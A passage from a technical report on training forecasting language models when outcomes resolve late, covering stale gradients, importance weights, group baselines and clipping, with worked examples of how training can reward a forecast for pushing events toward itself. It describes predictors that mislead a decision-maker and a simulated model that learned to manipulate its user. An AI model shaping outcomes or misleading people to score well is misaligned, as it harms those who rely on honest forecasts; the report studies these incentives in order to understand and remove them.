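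How much delay slows training also depends on noise. Without noise, according to *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018), delayed gradient descent is no better than waiting for each gradient to arrive before taking the next step. *The Error-Feedback Framework* (2019) shows that with noise, a constant delay affects only the part of the error that fades faster, so long training eventually converges at the same rate as it would without delay. Yes-or-no outcomes are very noisy. In the running example, the old gradient has a standard deviation of 0.98 around its mean of −0.4. Delay should therefore matter less for forecasts than the noise-free result suggests, if training lasts much longer than the delay.

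Delays also vary. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022) showed in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* that when many machines send in gradients at their own pace, shrinking or dropping unusually late gradients makes training speed depend on the average delay instead of the longest. A forecaster that mostly answers next-day questions could drop the gradients from a few year-long ones in the same way, but it would then learn little from year-long questions, which may differ from the rest. Koloskova and colleagues warn of this problem when machines hold different data, because smaller steps for late gradients favour the fast machines and training converges to the wrong objective.

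*Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025) also discards gradients older than a threshold, but has the machine start computing a new one at the current parameters. Maranjyan and colleagues proved that this achieves the best possible worst-case training time. The equivalent for a resolved question is to run the updated version on it and fit the outcome. This takes little compute, since the question and the answer are both on file. A forecasting developer seems to have little reason to choose the old gradient unless the training software had kept the original calculation open.

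### Storing weights and compensating for delay

PipeDream (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) divides a model's layers among several machines. Each batch of examples passes forward through the machines to produce a prediction, then backward to produce a gradient. To keep every machine busy, new batches enter before earlier ones have finished. In a four-machine example, the first machine runs batch 5 forward after batch 1 has updated its weights. By the time it runs batch 5 backward, batches 2, 3 and 4 have updated them too.

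If the backward pass used newer weights than the forward pass, the result would not be the gradient of the loss at any set of weights. PipeDream therefore stores the weights from the forward pass, computes the gradient with them, and applies it to the latest weights. The gradient is valid for the old model, but it is out of date by the time it is applied. A forecasting system would make the mistake PipeDream avoids if it combined the stored error Y − p_old with the updated version's derivative ∇p(θ_new), because the resulting update would not be the gradient of the score for either version.

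Delay compensation tries to bring the gradient up to date. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delay Compensation*, start from the first-order approximation

g(θ_new) ≈ g(θ_old) + ∇g(θ_old)(θ_new − θ_old).

This correction is exact for the Brier score in the running example. The gradient changes by −2 per unit of forecast and the forecast has moved by −0.5, so the correction adds 1.0 and changes the gradient from −0.4 to +0.6. Compensation can therefore do no better than fitting the outcome afresh, and the inherited shift remains.

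For the logarithmic score, the approximation is inaccurate over such a distance. It gives +4.2, while the fresh gradient is +1.4, so the step is in the right direction but three times as large as it should be.

A large network has too many parameters to compute ∇g in full. The method, DC-ASGD, replaces it with the square of each parameter's gradient times a tunable constant, and keeps a backup of the weights each machine started from. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, training with eight machines gave a test error of 10.26% without compensation and 8.57% with the better of DC-ASGD's two versions. A single machine without delay reached 8.65%. On the larger ImageNet collection, with 16 machines, compensation reduced the error only from 25.64% to 25.18%.

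### Delayed gradients in large language models

In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained language models with every gradient exactly one update late. They found that the damage from this delay depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most of their runs used either AdamW, long the standard optimizer, or newer ones such as Muon. They also tested a correction called error feedback, which calculates how the previous update would have differed if it had used the newly arrived gradient, and adds that difference to the current update.

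| Model and optimizer | Loss without delay | One update late | Late, with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters, AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| 360 million parameters, Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| 10 billion parameters, Muon | 1.906 | 1.911 | 1.906 |

More momentum, which makes each update rely more on past gradients, consistently reduced the damage. DC-ASGD-style compensation did not help. Its correction is proportional to the squared gradient, which is tiny because typical gradients in these models are around 0.00001. Multiplying the correction by up to a million made no visible difference, and multiplying it by more made training worse.

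Longer delays slow training more. In PipeDream's original schedule, the first of 32 stages applies gradients that are 31 updates old. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (Jung, Shin and Lee, 2026) measured the effect on a model with 95 million parameters. With 32 stages, the best existing method needed 4.24 times as many updates to reach a given loss as with one stage. Jung, Shin and Lee attribute much of this to the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's step separately. If the steep directions of the loss do not line up with individual parameters, the updates swing back and forth, and an old gradient may point the wrong way. Rotating the coordinates to line up with those directions cut the factor to 1.27.

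*Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) used high momentum to anticipate where the weights would be when the gradient arrived. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way ended up better than one trained without delay. But Zmushko and colleagues note that the same paper reported a loss increase of more than 0.2 with 16 stages.

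### From a few updates to several months

These results provide little evidence about forecasts that resolve months later. The 10-billion-parameter run trained on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 4 million, which took about 50,000 updates. If a question stayed open for the whole run, its gradient would be about 50,000 updates late, compared with a delay of one update here.

FutureWorld takes roughly 10 to 40 steps a day, so its one-day gap is about as long as the delay in a deep pipeline. A question open for 30 days would span 300 to 1,200 steps. At an unchanged learning rate, increasing the delay from 31 steps to 1,200 multiplies the delay penalty in Ilin and Richtárik's bound by about 1,500. A learning rate 39 times lower would cancel that increase, so the distance between the old and new parameters is a better guide to the harm than the length of the wait. A long wait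 during fine-tuning at a low learning rate may do less harm than a short one during initial training.

Sometimes there is no usable distance between the old and new models. If the developer has replaced the model with one of a different size, the old gradient has the wrong number of entries and cannot be added to the new model's weights. If the new model has the same shape but was trained from a different random start, the gradient can be added, but doing so is practically meaningless because the weight at a given position may play a different role in each model.

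### The credit in an old gradient

A gradient of the score computed on the old version averages 2(f(p_old) − p_old), the accuracy term for that version. Like fitting to the outcome, it gives neither version credit for influencing the outcome. It can also preserve less of the old version's influence than fitting does. In the bank-run example, fitting pulled an updated version that forecast 0.1 towards the published 0.9. The gradient from the old version averages zero, because 0.9 was accurate once published, so on average it leaves the updated version at 0.1.

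A stale policy gradient includes credit for influencing the outcome. If the program computes the gradient on the version that issued the forecast, using that version's own sampled forecasts, it estimates the full slope of the score at p_old. The comparison below is original to this report and assumes that the samples are close to the forecast shown.

| Response function | Forecast | Accuracy term | Influence credit | Sum |
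|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | p_old = 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | p_new = 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 + 0.25p | p_old = 0.8 | −0.6 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 + 0.25p | p_new = 0.3 | +0.15 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

The updated version receives the credit that was correct for a forecast of 0.8. That credit has the wrong sign for its own forecast of 0.3 under both response functions. The sums agree under the first function only because its slope is exactly one half.

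The mismatch shrinks as the gap between versions narrows. If the updated version would forecast 0.79, its own influence credit under the first response function is +0.29, while the stale policy gradient supplies +0.3. After a short delay, the updated version is therefore rewarded for influence almost exactly as if it had published the forecast itself.

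## Rewarding the updated version for a forecast it did not make

A stale policy gradient includes credit for influencing the outcome, but this credit fits the previous version's forecast. The importance weight, reinforcement learning's standard correction for old data, adjusts the credit to fit the updated version, even though that version published no forecast.

### The policy gradient

A policy gradient treats a forecast as an action that the model samples. Asked the same question twice, the model may answer 0.2 once and 0.4 the next time. Let π(p) be the probability that it answers p. The training program samples a forecast, waits for the outcome, computes the score, and changes the parameters in proportion to

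score × ∇log π(p).

The factor ∇log π(p) is the direction that makes the model more likely to answer p. Brier rewards are never positive, so no update makes the sampled forecast more likely. But bad forecasts get larger penalties than good ones, so on average probability moves towards the good ones.

Suppose that one version both issues the forecast and receives the update. After forecast p the event has probability f(p), so the version's average score is

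J = Σ π(p) S(p, f(p)),

summed over all possible forecasts. Since ∇π(p) equals π(p)∇log π(p), the gradient is

∇J = Σ π(p) S(p, f(p)) ∇log π(p),

which is the average of the update above. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general form of this result for language models.

The program differentiates the score when fitting an outcome, but here it uses only which forecasts scored well. The gradient therefore includes credit for influencing the outcome, since a forecast can score well because it made the event more predictable.

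Suppose publishing a forecast p gives the event probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and a model answers 0.2 or 0.4 equally often. The forecast of 0.4 is accurate once published and scores −0.24 on average. Publishing 0.2 makes the probability 0.3, so that forecast is too low by 0.1, but it scores −0.22 on average. Training therefore favours 0.2. If the event had probability 0.35 regardless of the forecast, 0.4 would score better, with an average of −0.23 compared with −0.25 for 0.2.

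*Performative gradient descent* explicitly computes the influence credit for a model that always gives the same forecast. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives the formula, which adds the ordinary gradient of the loss to the product of the loss and the rate at which the log-probability of the outcome changes with the parameters. For a Brier score on a yes-or-no question, these two terms reduce to the accuracy term and the influence credit, with their signs reversed because a loss is a negative reward. The method requires an estimate of how outcomes respond to the forecast, which a policy gradient doesn't need because it tries different forecasts and compares their scores.

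### How importance weights transfer the credit

Now let the issuing version answer p with probability π_old(p), while the updated version would answer p with probability π_new(p). As Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, point out, putting the old version's samples into the formula no longer gives the gradient of the new version's score. The importance weight

w(p) = π_new(p) / π_old(p)

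corrects this. Multiply each stored forecast's update by its weight and average over the forecasts the issuing version might have made:

Σ π_old(p) w(p) S(p, f(p)) ∇log π_new(p) = Σ π_new(p) S(p, f(p)) ∇log π_new(p).

The old probabilities cancel. The right-hand side is the gradient that the updated version would have received on average if it had published its own forecasts and been trained on the outcomes they produced. The algebra is standard, but its application to forecasts that influence outcomes is original. The result is exact, so it holds for a version gap of any size.

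The result holds only if people respond to a given forecast the same way whichever version made it. Strictly, the weight should be the ratio of the two versions' probabilities for everything that happened, including the outcome. If a published 0.9 leads to a bank run with the same probability under both versions, that probability is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A trainer therefore doesn't need to know f, or even that f depends on p, to pass on the credit. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) relies on the same cancellation for reinforcement learning in general, where the environment's behaviour drops out of the ratio. The requirement that people respond the same way fails if they react to a version's overall behaviour, which is the case *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies.

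For the estimate to be unbiased, the issuing version must also have been able to make every forecast that the updated version makes, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. If the issuing version never forecast 0.9, the stored data contain no information about the effect of forecasting 0.9, and reweighting the data cannot add it.

A language model writes out its reasoning before it gives a number, so the weight compares the probabilities of the whole response by multiplying one ratio per token. The proof still works if readers see the reasoning and react to it, because f can depend on the full text.

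Such products can become very large or very small, so many programs weight each token by its own ratio instead. Han and Hu show that this gives the gradient of a different objective, in which each token is credited with the reward the old version would have gone on to receive after it. If the updated version opens with an alarming paragraph, the update rewards that opening for the influence of the forecasts the old version would have made next. The updated version is therefore still rewarded for influence, but the reward depends partly on the old version's habits.

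Some methods pass the credit on to the updated version without weights. Treutlein and Hudson note that a program could learn the average score of each possible forecast from random samples and then choose the best. Those averages estimate S(p, f(p)), so they include the forecast's influence on the outcome. The current version need not have made the forecasts, as long as people still respond to them in the same way.

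### Two self-fulfilling forecasts

Suppose a model can forecast only 0.5 or 0.9, and the event then has whichever probability the model forecast. Both forecasts are fixed points, but 0.9 has the better expected score. The issuing version forecasts 0.9 half the time, and the updated version does so a tenth of the time.

| Forecast | Expected score | Issuing version's probability | Updated version's probability | Weight | Change in log-probability per unit of log-odds |
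|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.9 |

The updated version has one parameter, the log-odds of saying 0.9. The last column gives the slope of each forecast's log-probability in that parameter. If the updated version published its own forecasts, its average gradient would be

0.9 × (−0.25) × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.09) × 0.9 = 0.0225 − 0.0081 = +0.0144.

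With the issuing version's forecasts and the weights, it is

0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.25) × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.09) × 0.9 = +0.0144.

Training makes the updated version more likely to forecast 0.9, although 0.5 would have been just as accurate. If forecasts had no effect and the event always had probability 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 would score −0.41 on average, and both calculations would give −0.0144. The weights are the same in both cases, so the sign changes only because forecasts affect the event.

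The old data are slightly better than fresh data here. A single weighted update has a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.075 for an update on the updated version's own forecasts. Fresh data are noisier because the updated version would rarely forecast 0.9, and the few times it did so and was wrong would dominate the estimate. If the two versions swapped places, the weighted update would be noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.21 compared with 0.12. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* warns that the variance can grow without limit as the versions move apart.

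### Leaving out the weights

Omitting the correction does not remove the credit for influencing the outcome, and it makes the update depend on an arbitrary choice.

The baseline is a number, commonly the average score, that the program subtracts from every score to reduce noise. Han and Hu explain that subtracting a constant changes nothing on average when the program trains on a version's own samples or uses full weights, because the average of ∇log π(p) over that version's own forecasts is zero. The baseline must, however, be independent of the sampled forecast.

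Without weights, the average of ∇log π_new(p) over the old version's forecasts isn't zero. In the example it is 0.4, because the old version forecast 0.9 more often than the new version does.

| Update | Both forecasts self-fulfilling | No effect, event has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, or on the version's own forecasts | +0.0144 | −0.0144 |
| Unweighted, no baseline | −0.028 | −0.172 |
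| Unweighted, baseline equal to the old version's mean score | +0.040 | −0.040 |

The mean score is −0.17 in the self-fulfilling case, so subtracting it as a baseline adds 0.17 × 0.4 = 0.068 to the gradient and reverses its sign. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues proved in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that a negative baseline pulls the new version towards the version that generated the data, while a positive one pushes it away. The extra 0.068 is such a pull, and it reflects how often the old version said 0.9, not whether saying 0.9 was a good idea.

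In the unweighted rows, the gradient still depends on whether the forecasts influence the outcome. With no baseline, making the forecasts self-fulfilling raises the gradient by 0.144 without weights and by 0.0288 with them. The unweighted effect is five times as large because the issuing version forecast 0.9 five times as often as the updated version would.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where unweighted training ends if it keeps reusing the same old data. Applying their theorem to the self-fulfilling example gives these results:

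- With a baseline of −0.3, which is below the old version's mean score, the updated version ends up saying 0.9 about 81% of the time.
- With the mean itself as the baseline, it ends up always saying 0.9.
- With no baseline, the result depends on the start. A version that initially says 0.9 less than about 26% of the time ends up never saying it, and one above that level ends up always saying it.

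Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline below the old version's mean score, which guarantees that the updated version scores higher on average than the old one. If the forecaster can influence events, that improvement includes whatever it gains by making them more predictable.

Cao and colleagues analyse another approach without weights, which combines a penalty for moving away from a reference version with a baseline equal to the average penalized score in the old data. This does not reproduce the new version's gradient, but training stops changing the model once it reaches the policy with the best penalized score. In the example, with the issuing version as the reference, a penalty strength of 0.1 and a separate outcome for each forecast, that policy forecasts 0.9 with probability 0.83. If forecasts had no effect, that probability would be 0.17, so this approach also preserves the credit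 for influencing the outcome.

### Several forecasts, one outcome

So far each forecast has had its own outcome. GRPO compares each forecast's score with the average score of a group of forecasts on the same question. A real event happens only once, so the whole group shares one outcome, as FutureWorld's four attempts per question do. Suppose the developer publishes one forecast from the group, chosen without regard to its value, and keeps the others private. The derivation that follows is original.

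Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, show that one can read a group-relative update as a set of comparisons between pairs. For each pair, the program takes the difference between the two scores and shifts probability towards the better forecast. Under the Brier score, the difference between forecasts p_i and p_j on a shared outcome Y is

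(p_i − p_j)(2Y − p_i − p_j).

The higher forecast wins if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. The penalty q(1 − q) for the event's own uncertainty cancels out because it is the same for every member of the group. A published forecast therefore gains no advantage over the rest of its group merely by making the event more predictable.

The published forecast can still gain an advantage by moving the outcome towards itself and away from the other forecasts. If that forecast is p, its average advantage is the mean squared distance of the other forecasts from f(p), minus its own squared distance from f(p). An unpublished forecast does not affect the outcome, so its score has only an accuracy term.

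To see exactly what cancels, let μ be the model's average forecast and q̄ the average outcome probability. For sampled forecasts, take the accuracy term to be the policy gradient with the outcome probability held at q̄. The rest is influence credit. It comes from an extra score for each published forecast p:

| Baseline | Extra score from influence |
|---|---|
| None, or one that ignores the outcome | (f(p) − q̄)(2p − 1) |
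| Average of the other samples on the same outcome | (f(p) − q̄)(2p − 2μ) |

Using the group average replaces the 1 with 2μ. This removes the reward for pushing the outcome to the same side of one half as the average forecast, but leaves the reward for pushing it towards p and away from μ.

This breaks Han and Hu's condition on baselines. Normally, the other samples' scores are independent of the sample they are compared with. Here, the published forecast helps determine the outcome that the program uses to score every sample, so subtracting the other samples' average score changes the expected gradient.

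How much of the influence credit disappears depends on how widely the samples are spread. If they are close together, p − μ is small, and the cancellation removes nearly all of the credit for raising or lowering the typical forecast. At p = 0.3 in the running example, the influence credit of −0.2 disappears and the accuracy term of +0.1 remains. The same happens if the developer publishes the average of the samples, provided they scatter symmetrically. When f slopes upwards, the published sample is still rewarded for differing from the rest.

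In the two-forecast example, the samples are far apart, so little of the credit cancels. The updated version forecasts 0.9 a tenth of the time, and the figures below assume that it makes its own forecasts.

| Sample | Accuracy term | Influence credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, no group baseline | −0.0115 | +0.0259 | +0.0144 |
| Published, group baseline | −0.0115 | +0.0230 | +0.0115 |
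| Unpublished | −0.0115 | 0 | −0.0115 |

In a group of four with one published sample, the average is −0.0058, so training makes 0.9 less likely. In a group of two, the average is exactly zero, because the developer is equally likely to publish either of two differing forecasts, and the published one comes true and beats the other by 0.16 on average. GRPO includes each sample in its own baseline, but Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of four, that factor is three quarters.

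A developer could use the difference between published and unpublished samples by publishing one forecast and training only on the others. Treutlein and Hudson mention a related method, *decoupled approval*, which samples the action and the query for feedback separately and so puts a stop-gradient in front of the feedback. A forecaster trained this way would lose one training sample per question.

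#### Group baselines in trained forecasters

Developers of forecasting models choose between baselines for reasons unrelated to influence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on generated questions. Their most accurate system, an ensemble of seven runs, used ReMax, which they describe as having a learned baseline, and had a Brier score of 0.190 on the test questions. A version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation scored 0.192.

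The two methods were almost equally accurate, but they would treat a published live forecast very differently. A learned baseline that depends only on the question does not vary with the shared outcome, so it would leave intact the published sample's credit for influencing that outcome. The group average would cancel much of that credit when the samples were close together.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a recipe that combines group baselines with importance weights. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, with eight samples per question. On unseen questions from a forecasting tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0. The weights corrected for small differences between the sampling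 and training software. The training questions had already resolved, so the model's forecasts could not influence the outcomes. If a developer used the recipe on live, published questions, the weights would pass credit for influencing the outcome from the version that made the forecast to the updated version, and the group baseline would remove part of that credit.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues found that this made their model overconfident. Without further safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when they omitted the division. They explain that the division weakens the large penalties for rare, confident mistakes.

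If the samples are close together around μ, the standard deviation of their scores is proportional to the size of the error, |Y − μ|. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the size of the error and leaves only its sign. The average push on the forecast is then proportional to 2f(μ) − 1, so it is upward whenever the event is more likely than not, even if the forecast is already too high.

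With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the push is upwards for forecasts above 0.6 and downwards for those below it. A model that starts at 0.8 moves towards 1, and one that starts at 0.3 moves towards 0. This drift occurs even if nobody reads the forecasts, though it looks like a response to influence credit. A developer who saw published forecasts become extreme would have to rule out this drift before blaming influence.

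### Zero-sum scoring

Subtracting the other forecasters' scores can also be a deliberate way to remove the incentive to influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers several predictors who tell a decision-maker what would happen after each available action. The decision-maker picks an action and observes the outcome, and each predictor receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores on that outcome. A group-relative advantage has the same form if the average excludes the sample being scored.

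A single predictor can sometimes improve its expected score by misleading the decision-maker. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the predictor is rewarded with the logarithmic score. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action. If it claims that the first action succeeds with probability only 0.2, the decision-maker takes the second, which gives the predictor a higher expected score because the outcome is easier to predict.

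Hudson proved that with two or more predictors and a suitable decision rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Moving the decision towards a predictable action raises all the predictors' scores together, so none of them gains an advantage over the others. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which the training gradient included the effect of the predictions on the simulated user's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the model's predictions became more accurate for the actions the user chose, but its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy over all actions and the user's results both kept rising.

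In one variant, the opponent was a copy of the model behind a stop-gradient. When Hudson used this variant to retrain a model that had already learned to manipulate the user, it worked about as well as removing the model's influence from training. The algebra gives a similar result for a single published forecast. If the model and its copy both forecast p, the copy's score changes by f′(p)(2p − 1) as the outcome shifts. Subtracting that change cancels the credit for influencing the outcome and leaves 2(f(p) − p).

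Hudson also proved that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum scores of this kind can make honest reporting optimal, and concluded that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. GRPO comes close to a zero-sum score because its developers subtract the group average to reduce noise. But the guarantee covers predictions about each possible action, not a single sampled forecast that readers act on directly. Such a forecast can still score higher by moving the outcome closer to what it predicted.

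#### When the opponent is an older version

The cancellation also requires the baseline to match the version under training. If the stored group came from the issuing version, its average score reflects that version's forecasts. Let each version's samples lie close together, around p_old and p_new, and apply full importance weights to the updates but not to the scores in the baseline. A calculation like the one above then gives the published sample an influence credit of

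2f′(p_new)(p_new − p_old).

With a group baseline, the influence credit is zero when there is no version gap. In the running example, where p_old = 0.8 and p_new = 0.3, it is −0.5. Without the baseline it is −0.2, so the baseline makes the credit larger in magnitude here. Each unpublished sample has a gradient of 2(f(p_old) − p_new) = +0.6, the same as from fitting the outcome, including the inherited shift. In a group of four with one published sample, the average gradient is +0.35.

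These figures are averages, and importance weights between versions this far apart would be far too noisy to use. When the gap is small, the leftover credit is small too. If the updated version would forecast 0.79, the leftover credit is −0.01, compared with +0.29 without a group baseline. A trainer can remove it by multiplying each of the other samples' scores in the baseline by that sample's importance weight, which makes the baseline equal, on average, to the updated version's own baseline.

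## How much credit survives clipping, weight caps and age limits

Exact importance weights give the updated version the right credit on average, however far apart the two versions are. But when the gap is large, the estimate is so noisy that developers limit the weights or discard old data. Both change how much credit reaches the updated version, whether for forecasting accurately or for influencing the outcome.

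The experiments on these limits used tasks with fixed answers or goals, mostly mathematics problems. They show which limits keep training stable and at what lags. None measured influence, so any conclusion about influence credit is an inference from the formulas.

### Measuring the gap

Policy lag counts updates and is the easiest measure to record. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, distinguish it from policy drift, which is how far the two versions' token probabilities have moved apart. The usual measure of drift is the log-ratio

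d = log(π_new / π_old)

for each stored token. It is zero if both versions were equally likely to write that token.

Lag predicts drift poorly. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at lags of 1 and 8 updates. With plain GRPO, the average size of the log-ratio late in training was 0.0103 at lag 1 and 0.0110 at lag 8. With an added correction for differences between the sampling and training software, it rose from 0.0058 to 0.0218. They also point out that the log-ratio comes from both training updates and software differences, because two programs can compute different probabilities from the same weights. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer needs probabilities computed at the old weights to separate the two sources. A forecasting developer who changes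 software while questions are open would have to keep those weights.

The effective sample size measures what drift does to the estimate. For weights w₁ to w_B it is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals B if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. In the example with two self-fulfilling forecasts, the weights 1.8 and 0.2 are equally common, so the effective sample size is 61% of the actual one.

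One can also ask both versions the same questions and compare their forecasts. The inherited shift depends on how much the forecasts differ, which token statistics can miss. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that 80 to 95% of old tokens still passed a test for counting as the current model's own, even with 16 updates per batch of samples. But two 500-token answers that differ only in the first digit of the probability share 99.8% of their tokens and may still give very different forecasts.

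### Lag from generating and lag from waiting

A response ages while the model is writing it and again while it waits for training. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two. Suppose version v_t wrote token t, the trainer had reached version c when the response was complete, and it uses the response at version j. The average lag over T tokens is then

(1/T) Σ (j − v_t) = (1/T) Σ (c − v_t) + (j − c).

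The first term on the right is generation lag and the second is waiting lag. Late resolution adds only to waiting lag, because the forecast is complete on the day it is issued. Li and colleagues measured about 28 seconds per update with their method, which would be roughly 3,000 updates a day. At that speed, a forecast that takes ten minutes to write has at most 21 updates of generation lag, and a question open for 30 days adds about 92,000 updates of waiting lag.

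Li and colleagues first tested lag by itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using only responses that were at most k updates old. Early learning was slower with larger k and slowest at k = 8, the largest value they describe.

Their method, PACE, discards responses when too many finished ones have piled up. If the pool holds N responses and the target is N*, it aims to reject a share (N − N*)/N, smoothed over time. It rejects those with the highest score

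waiting lag + F × generation lag,

where F lies between 0 and 1 and is small if the model's probabilities for the text have changed little since it wrote them. This spares long answers to hard problems, which age during generation but may still fit the current model.

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Single answers, 8B model | With code execution, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 41.07% | 45.06% |
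| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| PACE, ignoring waiting lag | 36.15% | 44.18% |
| PACE, counting both lags fully | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

An update took 28 seconds with PACE and 97 seconds with synchronous training. Li and colleagues keep the full waiting penalty because their drift score covers only the period up to the end of generation and misses later changes. In a forecaster, the same penalty would first reject the questions that take longest to resolve. Scheduling can prevent a backlog in their setting, but a forecaster has to wait for an event such as an election to happen.

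### Why exact weights fail on long reasoning

The exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios, so the log-weight is the sum of the log-ratios. Suppose the log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. Over 2,000 tokens, the log-weight has a variance of 2,000 × 0.05² = 5. When the log-weight is roughly normal with variance σ², the effective sample size is the actual sample size multiplied by e^(−σ²), which is 0.7% here. FutureWorld's roughly 1,300 stored attempts per day would then have an effective sample size of about nine.

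The median weight is 0.08, but a few responses have weights large enough to keep the average at 1.

The assumed drift is realistic for some runs. Hu and colleagues measured a lower bound of 0.0007 to 0.0009 on the divergence between versions at lag 4, which implies that the per-token log-ratios have a standard deviation of at least about 0.04. Yang and colleagues found less drift with plain GRPO at lag 8. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, that drift would leave an effective sample size of 68% for responses of 2,000 tokens, but only 0.2% for 32,000 tokens, about the longest response they allowed.

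*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effective sample size of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at a lag of 10 updates. A few responses then dominated the updates, and accuracy dropped abruptly.

Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product but introduces an error in the objective. Hu and colleagues bound this error by 2A(Σε_t)², where A is the largest advantage (score minus baseline) and ε_t is the largest distance between the versions' probabilities at token t. If ε_t is 0.01 for each of 2,000 tokens, the bound is 800 times the largest advantage. That is far too loose to estimate the error, but it explains why they control drift over the whole response.

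*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) replaces the product of the preceding tokens' importance ratios with the smallest of those ratios, and reports strong results at lags of up to 271 updates. A forecaster usually writes its probability last, after many tokens that could each have a small ratio, so this rule would probably reduce the credit for the probability more than the credit for early reasoning.

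Token weights don't guarantee stability either. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compared four weighted methods, refreshing the sampling model every 64 updates. Two of the methods lost much of their accuracy in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

### The two forecasts under each limit

In the earlier example, the issuing version chose 0.9 over 0.5 half the time, and the updated version does so a tenth of the time. The baseline is the issuing version's mean score, which is −0.17 if the event's probability becomes whatever was forecast and −0.33 if it is always 0.5. The figures are average gradients with respect to the log-odds of saying 0.9, so a positive figure means the update makes 0.9 more likely. Each forecast counts as a single token.

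| Rule | Both forecasts self-fulfilling | No effect, event has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | +0.0144 | −0.0144 |
| PPO clipping at 0.2 | +0.0202 | +0.0144 |
| Weights capped at 1 | +0.0112 | −0.0112 |
| Forecasts with weights above 1.2 dropped | +0.0072 | −0.0072 |
| Forecasts with weights outside 0.5 to 1.5 dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Exact weights, step size scaled by effective sample size | +0.0112 | −0.0112 |

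With exact weights, the difference between the columns is 0.0288, which is how strongly the update responds to influence.

### Clipping

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO takes its clipping. For a sample with weight w and advantage A, it maximizes

min(wA, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where "clip" moves w to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. The gradient is then zero in two cases: a good sample whose weight is already above 1.2, and a bad sample whose weight is already below 0.8. Clipping removes updates that would move the new version further from the old one. It keeps those that would bring it back.

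In the self-fulfilling case, a forecast of 0.5 always has advantage −0.08. A forecast of 0.9 has advantage +0.16 when the event happens and −0.64 when it does not. Its weight is 0.2, so clipping drops the failures and keeps the successes:

| Part of the update | Exact weights | PPO clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 0.5 | +0.0072 | +0.0072 |
| Forecasts of 0.9 that came true | +0.0130 | +0.0130 |
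| Forecasts of 0.9 that failed | −0.0058 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0144 | +0.0202 |

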